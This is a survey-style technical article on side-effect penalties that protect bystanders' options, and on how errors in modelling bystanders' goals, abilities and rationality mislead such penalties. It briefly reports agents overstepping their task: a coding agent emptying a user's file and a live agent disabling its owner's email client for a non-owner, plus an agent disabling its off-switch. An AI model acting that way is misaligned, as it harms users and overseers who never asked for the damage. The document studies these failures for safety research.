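# Errors from wrong models of bystanders in penalties that protect other people's options

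## How a penalty on reducing others' options depends on a model of those others

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change that an AI agent makes to its surroundings while carrying out a task, and that the task did not call for. The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). A designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands on the shortest path. The robot gets no reward for leaving the vase upright, so it will probably knock it over. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also holds sockets, walls and furniture, and nobody can list everything worth protecting. An objective that mentions only the box gives no weight to the rest of the room, so an agent that optimises it may do a lot of damage for a tiny gain in reward.

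Software agents can now damage a user's files while completing the job they were given. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents small, harmless jobs and ran hidden tests for both the job and one particular kind of damage. In one job, the user wants a script that appends one file to another, renumbers the lines, and does not append the same material again on a second run. The agent's script meets the last requirement by emptying the source file, which the user never asked it to touch. The frontier agents finished 95% of the jobs on average, but only 37% without the damage. The 37% doesn't measure how agents perform in everyday use, because the benchmark kept only jobs on which some weaker agent had already caused the damage. Still, a user who checks only that the job is done will not notice the empty file.

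Amodei and colleagues treat avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding harm to other agents' interests, and they note that "if everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." One way to make this idea computable is to look at what people can still do once the agent has finished. A broken vase matters because someone may want to put flowers in it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) builds an objective on this idea, giving the agent extra reward for states from which many possible later tasks remain achievable. The designer then specifies possible tasks instead of listing objects such as vases, and in the paper every state of the environment is a possible goal.

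A penalty calculated from what the agent itself can still do may miss losses to other people, whose options can be very different. If a robot that can open every door leaves a key in a locked room, it can still get the key, but a person without access to that room can't. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of live agents with email accounts and shell access. One agent, which had no tool for deleting emails, disabled its email client altogether to keep a secret for someone who was not its owner. Its owner lost the use of that email too.

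An option-preservation penalty lowers an agent's score when its actions reduce what others can still achieve. The agent subject to the penalty is the acting agent, and a bystander is anyone who shares its environment and whom it has not been asked to serve. To compute the penalty, the acting agent needs a bystander model, meaning assumptions about which bystanders exist, what they may want, what they can do and how they choose.

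### States, values and baselines

A state is a full description of the environment at one moment: where the robot is, where the key is, which doors are open. An action moves the environment from one state to another, possibly with some randomness, and each step brings a numerical reward. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule for choosing actions. The value function of a policy gives the total reward that someone who follows it can expect from each state onward:

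$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,r_{t+k+1}\;\middle|\;s_t=s\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a person loses 1 point per step, with no discounting, and needs 6 steps to fetch a package. The value of the current state for that person is −6. If the robot then leaves the key 4 steps further away, the value falls to −10, and a penalty can count this 4-point loss.

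The penalty measures lost options against a comparison situation, called the baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized even for changes it did not cause. Amodei and colleagues point out that such an agent will resist the natural course of events and the actions of other people. An inaction baseline is instead the state the environment would have reached had the agent done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues tested the effect of the baseline in a simulated sushi bar, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer who will eat it. Eating the sushi rules out any future task that involves it. The agent took the dish off the belt about once per episode with no baseline, but left it there with an inaction baseline.

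Another version, called stepwise, compares each action with doing nothing at that step. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses this version because it does not penalize the agent several times for one action. The paper also adds a penalty that counts only decreases in value. Krakovna and colleagues found a case that the stepwise version misses. An agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, the broken vase is already the default outcome, so the agent gets no further penalty for leaving the door open. Krakovna and colleagues therefore run the baseline from the start of the episode.

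Either way, an inaction baseline makes the penalty depend on the bystander model a second time, because what would have happened if the agent had done nothing includes what the other people would have done. To predict that the sushi would disappear, the agent has to predict that a customer would eat it.

### The considerate objective

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, replaced the agent's own future abilities with other people's. Their acting agent learns by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with rewards. It works alone until it reaches a terminal state, where its task is over. Then the others take their turn, each following a fixed policy that the agent can neither control nor pay for. On every step before the end, the acting agent receives its own reward $r_1$ times a weight $\alpha_1$. On the last step, when it arrives in the final state $s'$,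 it receives

$$\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_{V\in\mathcal{V}}P(V)\,V(s')$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is a finite set of value functions the others might have, and $P(V)$ is the probability of each. The sum is the future return the others can expect, given the state in which the acting agent left the environment. Alamdari and colleagues call $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ caring coefficients. With $\alpha_1=1$ and $\alpha_2=0$ the agent is oblivious to everyone else, and with $\alpha_1=0$ it gives its own task no weight.

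Giving more weight to others, through a larger $\alpha_2$, is not always better, even with a perfect model. In a crafting game with a single key to the factory, an acting agent with $\alpha_2=0$ left with the key, so the next agent could not do its job. A small positive $\alpha_2$ made the acting agent return the key on its way out, with little or no loss of its own reward. At high values, it hauled materials to the factory for the next agent, which greatly reduced its own reward and lowered the average reward of the two.

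This formula also rewards the agent for helping, so it is not strictly a penalty. To penalise harm only, Alamdari and colleagues replace $V(s')$ with the smaller of $V(s')$ and $V(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, so the agent gets no reward for improvements. Another variant uses only the least favourable value function in the set. The two-stage arrangement is also a simplification. It fits a household robot that works while the residents are out reasonably well, but it doesn't fit a robot working in a shared office at noon.

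The formula represents people only through value functions. One $V$ may stand for one person, or several may stand for the different things a single person might want, and the acting agent need not know how many people there are. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, restate the approach with a robot chef in a dormitory kitchen and note that the environment model does not represent the students' actions explicitly. The robot's assumptions about the students must therefore already be built into the value functions and their probabilities.

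That makes the distribution convenient to write down but hard to get right. In an earlier version of the paper, also titled *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) suggest that one might get it by watching the environment, by simulation or by crowdsourcing, but say that they have not attempted the problem. In their experiments the acting agent mostly knows the others' value function for certain. The exception is a kitchen comparison, in which a rival method assumes the next cook has the robot's abilities. The experiments are therefore good evidence about what the objective does when the model is right. The 2022 paper warns that an inaccurate distribution may encourage behaviour that "fails to accommodate others or is actually harmful."

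### The mail room

In one of Alamdari and colleagues' experiments, a locked mail room holds packages. The acting agent, a robot, picks up the only key, collects a package, and must then leave the key in one of three places. One of five other users, A to E, may come for a package later. The robot does not know which one, so each has probability 1/5. Only C and D can enter Room 1. A, B, C and D can enter Room 2. Everyone can enter the Common Area, but it is far away.

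The experiment uses a version of the objective in which each user either can or cannot start the task of fetching a package. That is the same formula with a $V$ that equals 1 when the user can reach the key and 0 when not. The sum over $V$ then becomes the share of users served, and (without discounting, and leaving out the steps common to all three choices) the robot's score is

score = weight × share of users served − extra steps

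The weight is the caring coefficient $\alpha_2$, with $\alpha_1$ fixed at 1. This example assumes 0 extra steps for Room 1, 1 for Room 2 and 4 for the Common Area. The room access and the weights come from the experiment, but these step counts are illustrative.

| Key left in | Users who can reach it | Extra steps | Score, weight 1 | Score, weight 5 | Score, weight 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
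| Room 1 | C, D (40%) | 0 | 0.4 | 2 | 10 |
| Room 2 | A, B, C, D (80%) | 1 | −0.2 | 3 | 19 |
| Common Area | A, B, C, D, E (100%) | 4 | −3 | 1 | 21 |

The robot picks Room 1 at a weight of 1, Room 2 at 5, and the Common Area at 25. With the illustrative costs, the choice changes from Room 1 to Room 2 at a weight of 2.5, and from Room 2 to the Common Area at 15. The robot in the experiment made the same choices at weights of 1, 5, and 25.

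Alamdari and colleagues suggest reading the caring coefficient as a budget, the amount of trouble the agent will take so that others can act. At a weight of 25, each of the five users is worth 5 steps. Going from Room 2 to the Common Area takes 3 more steps and makes the key available to one more user, E, so the robot goes. That choice depends on the assumptions that E exists, wants a package, cannot enter Room 2, and would come and get the key.

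### Four inputs, two ways to fail

Each of those four facts about E corresponds to an input of any bystander model, and the definition of the value function shows where each input is used.

- Who is present. This fixes which value functions are in the set $\mathcal{V}$ at all, and how much probability each gets.
- What they want. Goals enter through the reward $r$ inside each value function. If the agent is unsure of someone's goal, it can spread $P$ over several candidates.
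- What they can do. Abilities enter through the actions open to a person and the effects of those actions. In the mail room this is the list of who can enter which room.
- How they choose. The policy $\pi$ inside the value function describes this. The mail-room score takes for granted that a user who can reach the key will find it and use it. A user who only ever looks in Room 1 gets no package from a key in the Common Area, although on paper the option is open.

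*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes an objective that avoids guessing anyone's actual goals. It uses the discounted probability that each human attains each goal they might have, and combines these probabilities over goals, people and time, with extra weight on the people who have the least power. The calculation needs a set of humans, a set of possible goals for each, a model of how the world responds to their actions, and a model of how a human behaves given a goal. Using a set of possible goals instead of each person's actual goal makes one of these inputs less demanding, but the other three are as demanding as before.

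An error in any of the four can lead the agent to over-protect or under-protect other people's options. Over-protection means keeping open an option that nobody uses. If E has moved to another building, the robot's three extra steps from Room 2 to the Common Area help nobody. Under-protection means failing to keep open an option that someone relies on. For example, the robot wrongly thinks E can enter Room 2, leaves the key there, and E gets no mail.

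Over-protection is likely to get more attention than under-protection because it slows the agent at its own task, and whoever assigned the task will notice sooner or later. Under-protection makes the agent look efficient while harming someone who never gave it instructions and may have no way to complain. A developer who tunes the caring coefficient by watching how well the task goes will mostly notice over-protection.

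### How much a wrong model can cost

There is a general limit on the damage. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true score of a policy, calculated with the right bystander model, and $\hat J(\pi)$ the score under the agent's model. Suppose the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, whatever the policy. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that is truly best and $\hat\pi$ the one that looks best to the agent. The loss from using the wrong model splits into three parts:

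$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big]$$

Each outer bracket is at most $\varepsilon$ by assumption. The middle bracket is zero or less because $\hat\pi$ has the highest modelled score. So the agent loses at most $2\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the model both underrates the best policy and overrates a bad one. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give this argument for an agent that plans with an approximate model of its environment.

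Their main result traces $\varepsilon$ to errors in the model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, no value can exceed 10. If the model has the rewards right but puts 5% of the probability on the wrong next state at every step, their formula shows that the value can be off by as much as 3.1, nearly a third of the maximum. (The older bound gives 4.5.) The same arithmetic applies when the agent is slightly wrong about a bystander's abilities or habits, since either mistake changes the probabilities of where that person goes next. A mistake about the person's goals changes the rewards. The small errors at each step add up to a finite total, which better data about the person reduces.

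Suppose instead that the robot's model omits E and gives A, B, C and D a probability of 1/4 each. At a weight of 25, the modelled scores are 12.5 for Room 1, 24 for Room 2 and 21 for the Common Area, so the robot leaves the key in Room 2. The true scores are still 10, 19 and 21. The largest gap between the modelled and true scores is 5, at Room 2, so the bound on the loss is 10, while the actual loss is 21 − 19 = 2.

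The bound holds, but it limits only the loss in the total score, which can be small even when one person loses everything. Here the 2-point loss is the 5 points lost by excluding E minus the 3 steps the robot saved, and E cannot get a package at all.

The robot also cannot find out that $\varepsilon$ is 5, because measuring the gap requires the true objective, which includes E. Even if the robot studies A, B, C and D until it predicts every step they take, the error at Room 2 will not change. When the model describes someone badly, there is at least a value function to correct, but when it leaves someone out, there is none. Leaving someone out amounts to assuming that nothing the robot does matters to that person, so the error can be as large as everything that person stands to lose.

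Raising the caring coefficient makes this worse. In the model without E, Room 2 already serves everybody, so no coefficient is large enough to send the robot to the Common Area. At a coefficient of 250, the robot still picks Room 2, whose true score is 199, compared with 246 for the Common Area. The loss has grown from 2 to 47.

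## Wrong guesses about what bystanders want

The considerate objective multiplies each value function by a probability, $P(V)$, so the acting agent needs a probability for everything a bystander might want. A designer can set these probabilities in advance, or the agent can estimate them by watching people, usually with goal recognition, which infers goals from observed actions. Errors in goal recognition then produce wrong weights in the penalty.

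### From observed actions to probabilities

Suppose an observer has a list of candidate goals and has seen some of the things a person did, possibly with gaps. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, turned this into a set of ordinary planning problems. For each goal $G$ on the list, a planning program works out the cost of the best plan that fits the observations $O$, and the cost of the best plan that doesn't. The difference is

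$$D(G)=c(G,O)-c(G,\text{not }O)$$

If $D$ is negative, the person's actions lie on the cheap way to $G$. If $D$ is positive, someone who wanted $G$ has gone out of their way. The probability of seeing those actions from a person who wants $G$ is

$$P(O\mid G)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta D(G)}}$$

The positive number $\beta$ sets how reliably the person takes the cheaper plan. When $\beta$ is close to 0, the probability is about one half for every goal, and the observations tell the observer nothing. When $\beta$ is large, even a small detour nearly rules a goal out. People who choose this way are Boltzmann-rational: they choose better actions more often, but not always. Bayes' rule then combines the result with the prior $P(G)$, the probability the observer gave each goal beforehand:

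$$P(G\mid O)=\frac{P(O\mid G)\,P(G)}{\sum_{G'}P(O\mid G')\,P(G')}$$

The formula compares only the best plan that fits the observations with the best plan that doesn't. If four plans for $G$ cost the same and one of them fits the observations, counting plans would give the observations a 1 in 4 chance, but the formula gives them one half. Ramírez and Geffner accept this as an approximation. The answer also depends on the planner that supplies the costs. In one test, the observer saw 10% of someone's moves and had to guess which of 20 words they were spelling with blocks. With an optimal planner, there were 6 top candidates on average, and the right word was always among them. A fast planner that stopped at the first plan it found gave fewer than 2 top candidates, and the right word was never among them.

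Even with exact costs, it can take a long time for the right goal to be ranked most likely. In Ramírez and Geffner's main example, someone crosses a grid towards one of six goals by a slightly roundabout path. Three wrong goals rank highest until step 3, two wrong goals rank highest after step 7, and the true goal ranks highest alone only after step 11. An agent that had to commit to a guess at step 7 would have protected the wrong options.

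Perfectly efficient behaviour can mislead the observer too. Suppose there are three goals, one to the left, one straight up and one to the right, and the person's first move is up. An efficient walker might start that way for any of them. But someone heading for the goal straight up would lose 2 steps by starting differently, while someone heading for either of the others would lose none. With $\beta=1$ and equal priors, the goal straight up therefore gets 47% and the other two get 27% each. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant that subtracts the length of the best plan of any kind, rather than the best plan that avoids the observed move. Under that variant the three goals tie, so an agent that protects every tied goal protects all three.

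### One detour in the mail room

At a caring coefficient of 25, the robot takes the 3 extra steps to the Common Area for E's sake as long as the probability that E is the next user is above 0.12 (3/25). That probability starts at 0.2.

Now the robot sees E turn left at a junction, towards the copier. If E is coming for a package, the left turn makes the trip 2 steps longer, so $D=2$. If E is going somewhere else, the turn is on the way and avoiding it would add 2 steps, so $D=-2$. These step counts are illustrative. Because the two values are equal in size and opposite in sign, the turn multiplies the odds that E is coming for a package by $e^{-2\beta}$.

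| $\beta$ | P(turn), E is next | P(turn), E is not next | P(E is next) after the turn | Score, Room 2 | Score, Common Area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.200 | 19.0 | 21 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.132 | 20.7 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.084 | 21.9 | 21 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.033 | 23.2 | 21 |

With $\beta=0.25$ the key still goes to the Common Area. With $\beta=1$ it goes to Room 2, where E can't reach it. The switch happens at about 0.30. E does the same thing in every row, and only the robot's assumption about how reliably E takes short routes changes. $\beta$ has no natural value because it multiplies the length of the detour, so the right $\beta$ changes if the designer measures that length in metres instead of steps. A low $\beta$ may also fail to protect E when the detour is longer. If the detour took 4 steps instead of 2, the probability would fall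 to 0.084 even at $\beta=0.25$.

Suppose the right setting for E is 0.25, but the robot uses 1. Under the true probabilities, Room 2 scores 20.7 and the Common Area scores 21, so the robot loses only 0.3 points by wrongly choosing Room 2. As when the model left E out, the total barely reflects E's loss.

### The true goal is not on the list

Goal recognition normally assumes that the person's real goal is among the candidates. Meneguzzi and colleagues state that the standard definition includes this assumption. If the real goal is not among the candidates, the observer's model is misspecified. Bayes' rule still makes the probabilities add up to 1, so the missing goal's share goes to whichever listed goals fit the behaviour best. More observation doesn't fix this, and usually makes the observer more confident in one of the wrong goals.

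In the mail room, E might want to make a copy and then fetch a package. The robot's list has only "fetch a package" and "go somewhere else", so the robot treats a turn towards the copier as strong evidence that E isn't fetching a package. Suppose E stops at the copier on half of the trips that end in the mail room. With that errand on the list, the turn has a probability of 0.5 if E is the next user, instead of 0.12. At $\beta=1$, this raises the probability that E is next from 0.033 to 0.124, just enough for the key to go to the Common Area.

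The designer could list more goals, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten errands can be combined in more than a thousand ways. For a test domain about attacks on computer servers, Ramírez and Geffner had to list combinations of attacks as separate goals. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) also use a finite list in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, but they point out that the space of goals people pursue is easily infinite.

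### The observer is wrong about what the person could do

The costs in $D$ come from a model of which actions the person has and what they do. Pereira (2020), in *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*, notes that most recognition methods take this model to be complete and correct. Suppose the short route to the mail room goes through a door that E's badge doesn't open, and the robot doesn't know this. The copier corridor is then E's only way to the mail. Every plan for fetching a package contains the left turn, so $D$ is minus infinity and the turn has probability 1 if E is fetching a package. At $\beta=1$, the turn raises the probability that E is next from 0.2 to 0.22 if the robot has the right map, but lowers it to 0.033 if the robot has the wrong one.

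Pereira and Meneguzzi (2018), in *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models*, measured how goal recognition degrades as the observer knows less about the actions. They took 15 standard planning domains and marked between 20% and 80% of the conditions and effects of actions as merely possible. For example, the observer might not know whether lighting a gas burner requires pressing a spark button. Their method counts landmarks, facts that every plan for a goal must bring about at some point, and favours the goals with the largest share already achieved.

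Uncertainty in the model caused opposite errors in two domains, both tested with half of the actions observed. In the server-attack domain, one version of the method found the right goal in 94% of problems when 20% of the model was uncertain, but in only 31% when 80% was. In a domain about carrying keys across a grid, accuracy rose from 67% to almost 100% as uncertainty increased, but the method returned 4.0 candidates per problem instead of 1.1, out of about 9, because it had too little information about the actions to tell the goals apart. An acting agent that protects whatever the recogniser returns would under-protect people in the server domain and over-protect them on the grid, despite the excellent accuracy figure for the grid.

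A mistaken belief about someone's options can also reverse the conclusion about what they want. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys the more expensive of two packages because they had no real chance to judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't know this will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the paper's worst case, the person's choice is, by their actual preferences, the worst of the options the robot believes they had, so the robot updates strongly towards the opposite of what they want. A penalty based on that inference would lead the robot to keep open the options the person is trying to avoid.

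The same trouble arises when the observer doesn't know what the person's decisions depend on. Albrecht and Stone warn in their 2018 survey, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, that predictions can then be very unreliable. If E collects mail only on days when a certain colleague is in, and the robot doesn't know that the colleague matters, E's visits look random.

### The person plans badly, or only a little way ahead

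The formula for $P(O\mid G)$ gives some probability to people taking inefficient routes, but none to their failing. Suppose E sets out for a package, leaves the badge on a desk, and the door locks behind them. No plan consistent with what the robot saw now ends with a package, so $D$ is infinite and $P(O\mid G)$ is exactly 0. Bayes' rule then sets the probability that E wanted a package to 0, and no later evidence can raise it.

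Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built a method for this case, Sequential Inverse Plan Search. It assumes that a person puts a limited, random amount of effort into looking ahead, carries out the resulting partial plan, and then plans again. The observer keeps a set of guesses, each a goal together with a partial plan, extending them as new actions come in and dropping those that stop matching. In one example, someone in a maze uses their only key on the first door to a blue gem, without noticing that the gem needs two more keys from elsewhere. The person can no longer get the gem, but the method still infers that they wanted it.

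Eight volunteers watched ten such walks and rated the likely goals. The method's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.89, against 0.51 for a baseline that models the person as Boltzmann-rational. The baseline did worse partly because it treats turning back as ordinary noise, so it kept predicting a goal after the walker had visibly abandoned it.

The accuracy results are less one-sided. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used two versions of the Boltzmann-rational baseline. The version that an observer could actually run did badly in three of four domains, largely because its calculation didn't finish in the time allowed, so its results reflect limited computing time as much as the quality of its model of people. The other version was given the whole path in advance, which no real observer could have. Three quarters of the way through a path, this version ranked the true goal first more often than Sequential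 Inverse Plan Search in all four domains, for example in 96% of cases against 91% in a word-spelling task. A quarter of the way through, Sequential Inverse Plan Search was ahead in three of the four domains. It also put far more probability on the true goal, for example 0.83 against 0.29 halfway through the spelling task. These probabilities matter more than the ranking for a penalty that uses them as weights. On the paths of five real people, Sequential Inverse Plan Search ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in the spelling task.

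*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compares an observer who knows a person's type of irrationality with one who always assumes Boltzmann rationality. Using the wrong model made the observer's estimate of what the person wants much worse than the irrationality itself did. In their example, a person who sees only a few steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby, not knowing about a larger one further away. The Boltzmann observer concludes that the near reward must be worth about as much as the far one. In a penalty, that error gives too little weight to the long-term goals of the people who are worst at pursuing them.

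### Behaviour alone does not settle the goal

The left turn at the junction has a probability of 0.88 if E is going elsewhere and $\beta=1$. It has the same probability if E is coming for a package and $\beta=-1$, since $\beta D$ is $-2$ in both cases. A negative $\beta$ describes someone who usually takes the worse route, perhaps because they have misread the floor plan. As long as the two destinations give equal and opposite values of $D$, the robot cannot tell which explanation is true, however many junctions it watches E pass.

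An observer cannot tell from any record of behaviour whether a person perfectly maximises some reward function $R$, perfectly minimises $-R$, or follows a fixed set of habits and wants nothing. Preferring the simplest description doesn't help much, because adding two minus signs hardly lengthens a description, and the one with no goals may well be the shortest.

In everyday life we assume that other people are roughly competent, so nobody worries about this. If a colleague walks to the canteen at noon, they want lunch. An acting agent can make the same assumption, but it has to start with it, because the colleague's behaviour can't confirm it. The milder failures of this assumption are the ones likely to cause trouble. Someone who passes the copier out of habit on the way to the mail room looks just like someone who wants to use it, and what happens to E's package depends on which the robot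 assumes.

### How far a small error carries

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how large the error in the inferred reward can be when the assumed model of how people choose is slightly wrong. The paper represents the reward by a set of numbers $\theta$ and measures the error in the human model by the KL divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts draws from another.

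Hong and colleagues prove that a nearly correct model of a person can still lead an observer to a badly wrong estimate of $\theta$. In any environment with continuous actions, for any set of observed actions and any margin, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that margin of the model in every situation and whose most likely behaviour is exactly what the observer saw. The squared error of the observer's estimate for this person is more than half of the largest possible. The proof gives the person a narrow spike of probability at exactly the actions in the data. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, since someone who often reaches for a cup at one exact angle will usually also reach for it at nearby angles.

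They get a positive result by assuming that both the person's behaviour and the model of it respond smoothly to $\theta$, in a sense they make precise with a constant $c$. The average error then has a limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\times\text{(average divergence between person and model)}$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the true value and $\tilde\theta$ is the estimate, so a more accurate human model gives a smaller upper bound on the error. Experiments tested this prediction in small grid worlds, with simulated people who overrated their control over events or cared too much about the near future, and in a lunar landing game with ten human players. In every case, the reward error shrank as the human model became more accurate.

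This is decent evidence that ordinary modelling errors do only moderate damage, but the tests had a single unknown number to infer, such as the position of the landing pad. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data single out one reward, which sets aside the problem that different goals can produce identical behaviour. They mention earlier work which found that learning people's biases without prior knowledge is difficult. Their limits on the divergence can also be too loose to be useful. For example, with five actions, rewards up to 1, and a person who discounts the future by 0.8 per step where the model assumes 0.9, their formula for short-sightedness gives a limit of 50. If the model gives every action at least a 1% chance, the divergence can't exceed 4.6 anyway.

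The mail room adds another difficulty because the robot's choice changes abruptly. As $\beta$ moves from 0.29 to 0.31, the robot's probability for E barely changes, but the key moves from a place E can reach to one E can't. Hong and colleagues deliberately measure the error in the reward rather than in an agent's later behavior, because in some environments a small error in the reward leads to a large difference in outcome. A penalty with a threshold creates this problem for anyone near the threshold.

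### Language models as observers

An acting agent built on a language model might skip the planner and guess what people want. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested this on four planning domains in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*. Each model read a formal description of the domain, a list of candidate goals (14.5 on average) and some of the observed actions, then gave each goal a probability. The comparison method counts landmark actions. Either method is scored as correct if the true goal is among those it ranks joint first, so the number of goals it returns also matters.

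| Observer | 10% of actions seen | 50% seen | All seen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landmark method | 45% correct, 1.3 goals | 69%, 1.1 | 99%, 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67%, 4.9 | 77%, 2.7 | 97%, 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47%, 4.6 | 45%, 1.7 | 79%, 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44%, 4.1 | 36%, 2.0 | 45%, 1.8 |

A fourth model, Qwen 3.5-9B, often returned nothing. GPT-4o gained almost nothing from seeing the whole plan instead of a tenth of it. It relies on its prior about what people do in such settings, so an agent built on it would protect typical goals whatever the person was doing. When GPT-5.4 saw 30% of the actions instead of 10%, it cut its candidate goals from 4.6 to 2.0, and its accuracy fell from 47% to 37%. It was discarding true goals faster than the evidence justified. Gusmão and colleagues found overconfidence in all the models when evidence was limited, and a tendency to neglect goals in the middle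 of the list.

These figures probably understate what language models can do, because the models had to give their probabilities before their reasoning and OpenAI has released stronger models since. But the domains were easier than an office, because the list always contained the true goal and every observed action was accurate.

### Protecting the guess or protecting the list

Suppose the recogniser predicts which of the five mail-room users will come next, is right 80% of the time, and spreads its errors evenly over the other four. The robot could treat the prediction as certain and, from the places that user can reach, choose the one where leaving the key takes the least effort. It could instead assign 80% to the predicted user and 5% to each of the others, and choose the option that scores best under those probabilities. Or it could ignore the recogniser and always walk to the Common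 Area.

| Robot's rule | Next user can reach the key | Average extra steps | Score | Who misses out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust the name | 92% | 1.2 | 21.8 | E on 20% of E's visits, A and B on 10% of theirs |
| Use the probabilities | 96% | 1.6 | 22.4 | E on 20% of E's visits |
| Always the Common Area | 100% | 4 | 21.0 | Nobody |

C and D can enter every room, so the recogniser's mistakes never harm them. E has the fewest options and is harmed the most. Using the probabilities protects A and B, but not E, whose probability of 5% is below the 12% threshold. E's probability falls below that threshold once the recogniser is right more than 52% of the time, so a better recogniser can leave E worse off.

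Goal recognition does the most harm when the agent trusts it too much. Acting on the name the recogniser gives beats going to the Common Area only if the recogniser is right at least 72% of the time. In Gusmão and colleagues' tests, the landmark method needed to see more than half of the actions to reach that accuracy, and GPT-5.4 needed nearly all of them. A robot that knows its recogniser is right only 45% of the time, and uses accurate probabilities, goes to the Common Area every time. If it wrongly believes the recogniser is right 80% of the time, it usually chooses Room 2. Its score falls only from 21 to 20.65, but E misses out on 55% of visits.

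Protecting the whole list takes 4 steps per trip instead of 1.2, a small increase here because one place serves everybody. One resource often serves many goals. Alamdari and colleagues recount that Turner and colleagues penalised an agent for changing its own ability to pursue a set of randomly chosen reward functions, and that in some simple problems this was enough for it to avoid side effects. Nobody had to guess the right goal, presumably because an intact room is useful for almost anything. But random goals are a poor guide to options that only one unusual goal depends on, such as E's key in the Common Area.

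A longer list can also weaken the protection it is supposed to provide. Probabilities add up to 1, so each new candidate takes weight from the rest. If $n$ errands are equally likely and only one needs the Common Area, the robot goes there only while $1/n$ is above 0.12. It does so for eight errands but not for nine. Alamdari and colleagues have a version of the objective that gives each person $i$ a separate caring coefficient $\alpha_i$ and a separate distribution over goals:

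$$\gamma\sum_i\alpha_i\sum_j P(V_{ij})\,V^{(i)}_j(s')$$

Here $V^{(i)}_j$ is the $j$-th value function that person $i$ might have. The possible goals of A to D no longer reduce the probability given to E's goals. With a coefficient of 5 per person, the robot walks the 3 extra steps as long as it thinks E is more than 60% likely to want a package. But E's possible goals still share a total probability of 1, so a robot that considers many other things E might want will stop protecting E's mail.

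The designer can prevent that by giving every option on the list a fixed weight, regardless of the recogniser's output. The robot then spends time keeping every option open, including those nobody will use. Ten options that each take 3 steps to keep open add 30 steps to every trip, and a designer who sees the robot spend most of its time on this will be tempted to shorten the list.

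## Assuming bystanders have the agent's own abilities

Even with a correct list of what E might want, the robot needs a model of E's abilities to judge whether E can get it. The easiest model to use is the robot's own abilities, so that if the robot could still fetch a package, it assumes E could too. Three well-known measures of side effects, published between 2018 and 2020, calculate lost options from the agent's own abilities, although their designers were mostly thinking about the agent's future and not about other people.

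### What the early measures calculate

Relative reachability, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, starts from how easily the agent can get from a state $x$ to a state $y$:

$$R(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

$N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ needs, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. So $R$ is 1 when the agent is already in $y$ and 0 when it can never get there. The penalty is the average fall in $R$ over all states, from the baseline state $b$ to the current state $s$:

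$$d(s;b)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y\in S}\max\big(R(b;y)-R(s;y),\,0\big)$$

The maximum in the first formula covers only the acting agent's policies. A state therefore counts as available even if only the agent can reach it, and as out of reach from the start if only a person can.

Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces the target states with a set of reward functions $R_i$. Here $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent can expect under $R_i$ if it takes action $a$ now, and $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing:

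$$\text{penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i\big|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

The penalty uses an absolute value so that it covers gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that disables its own off-switch gains ability.

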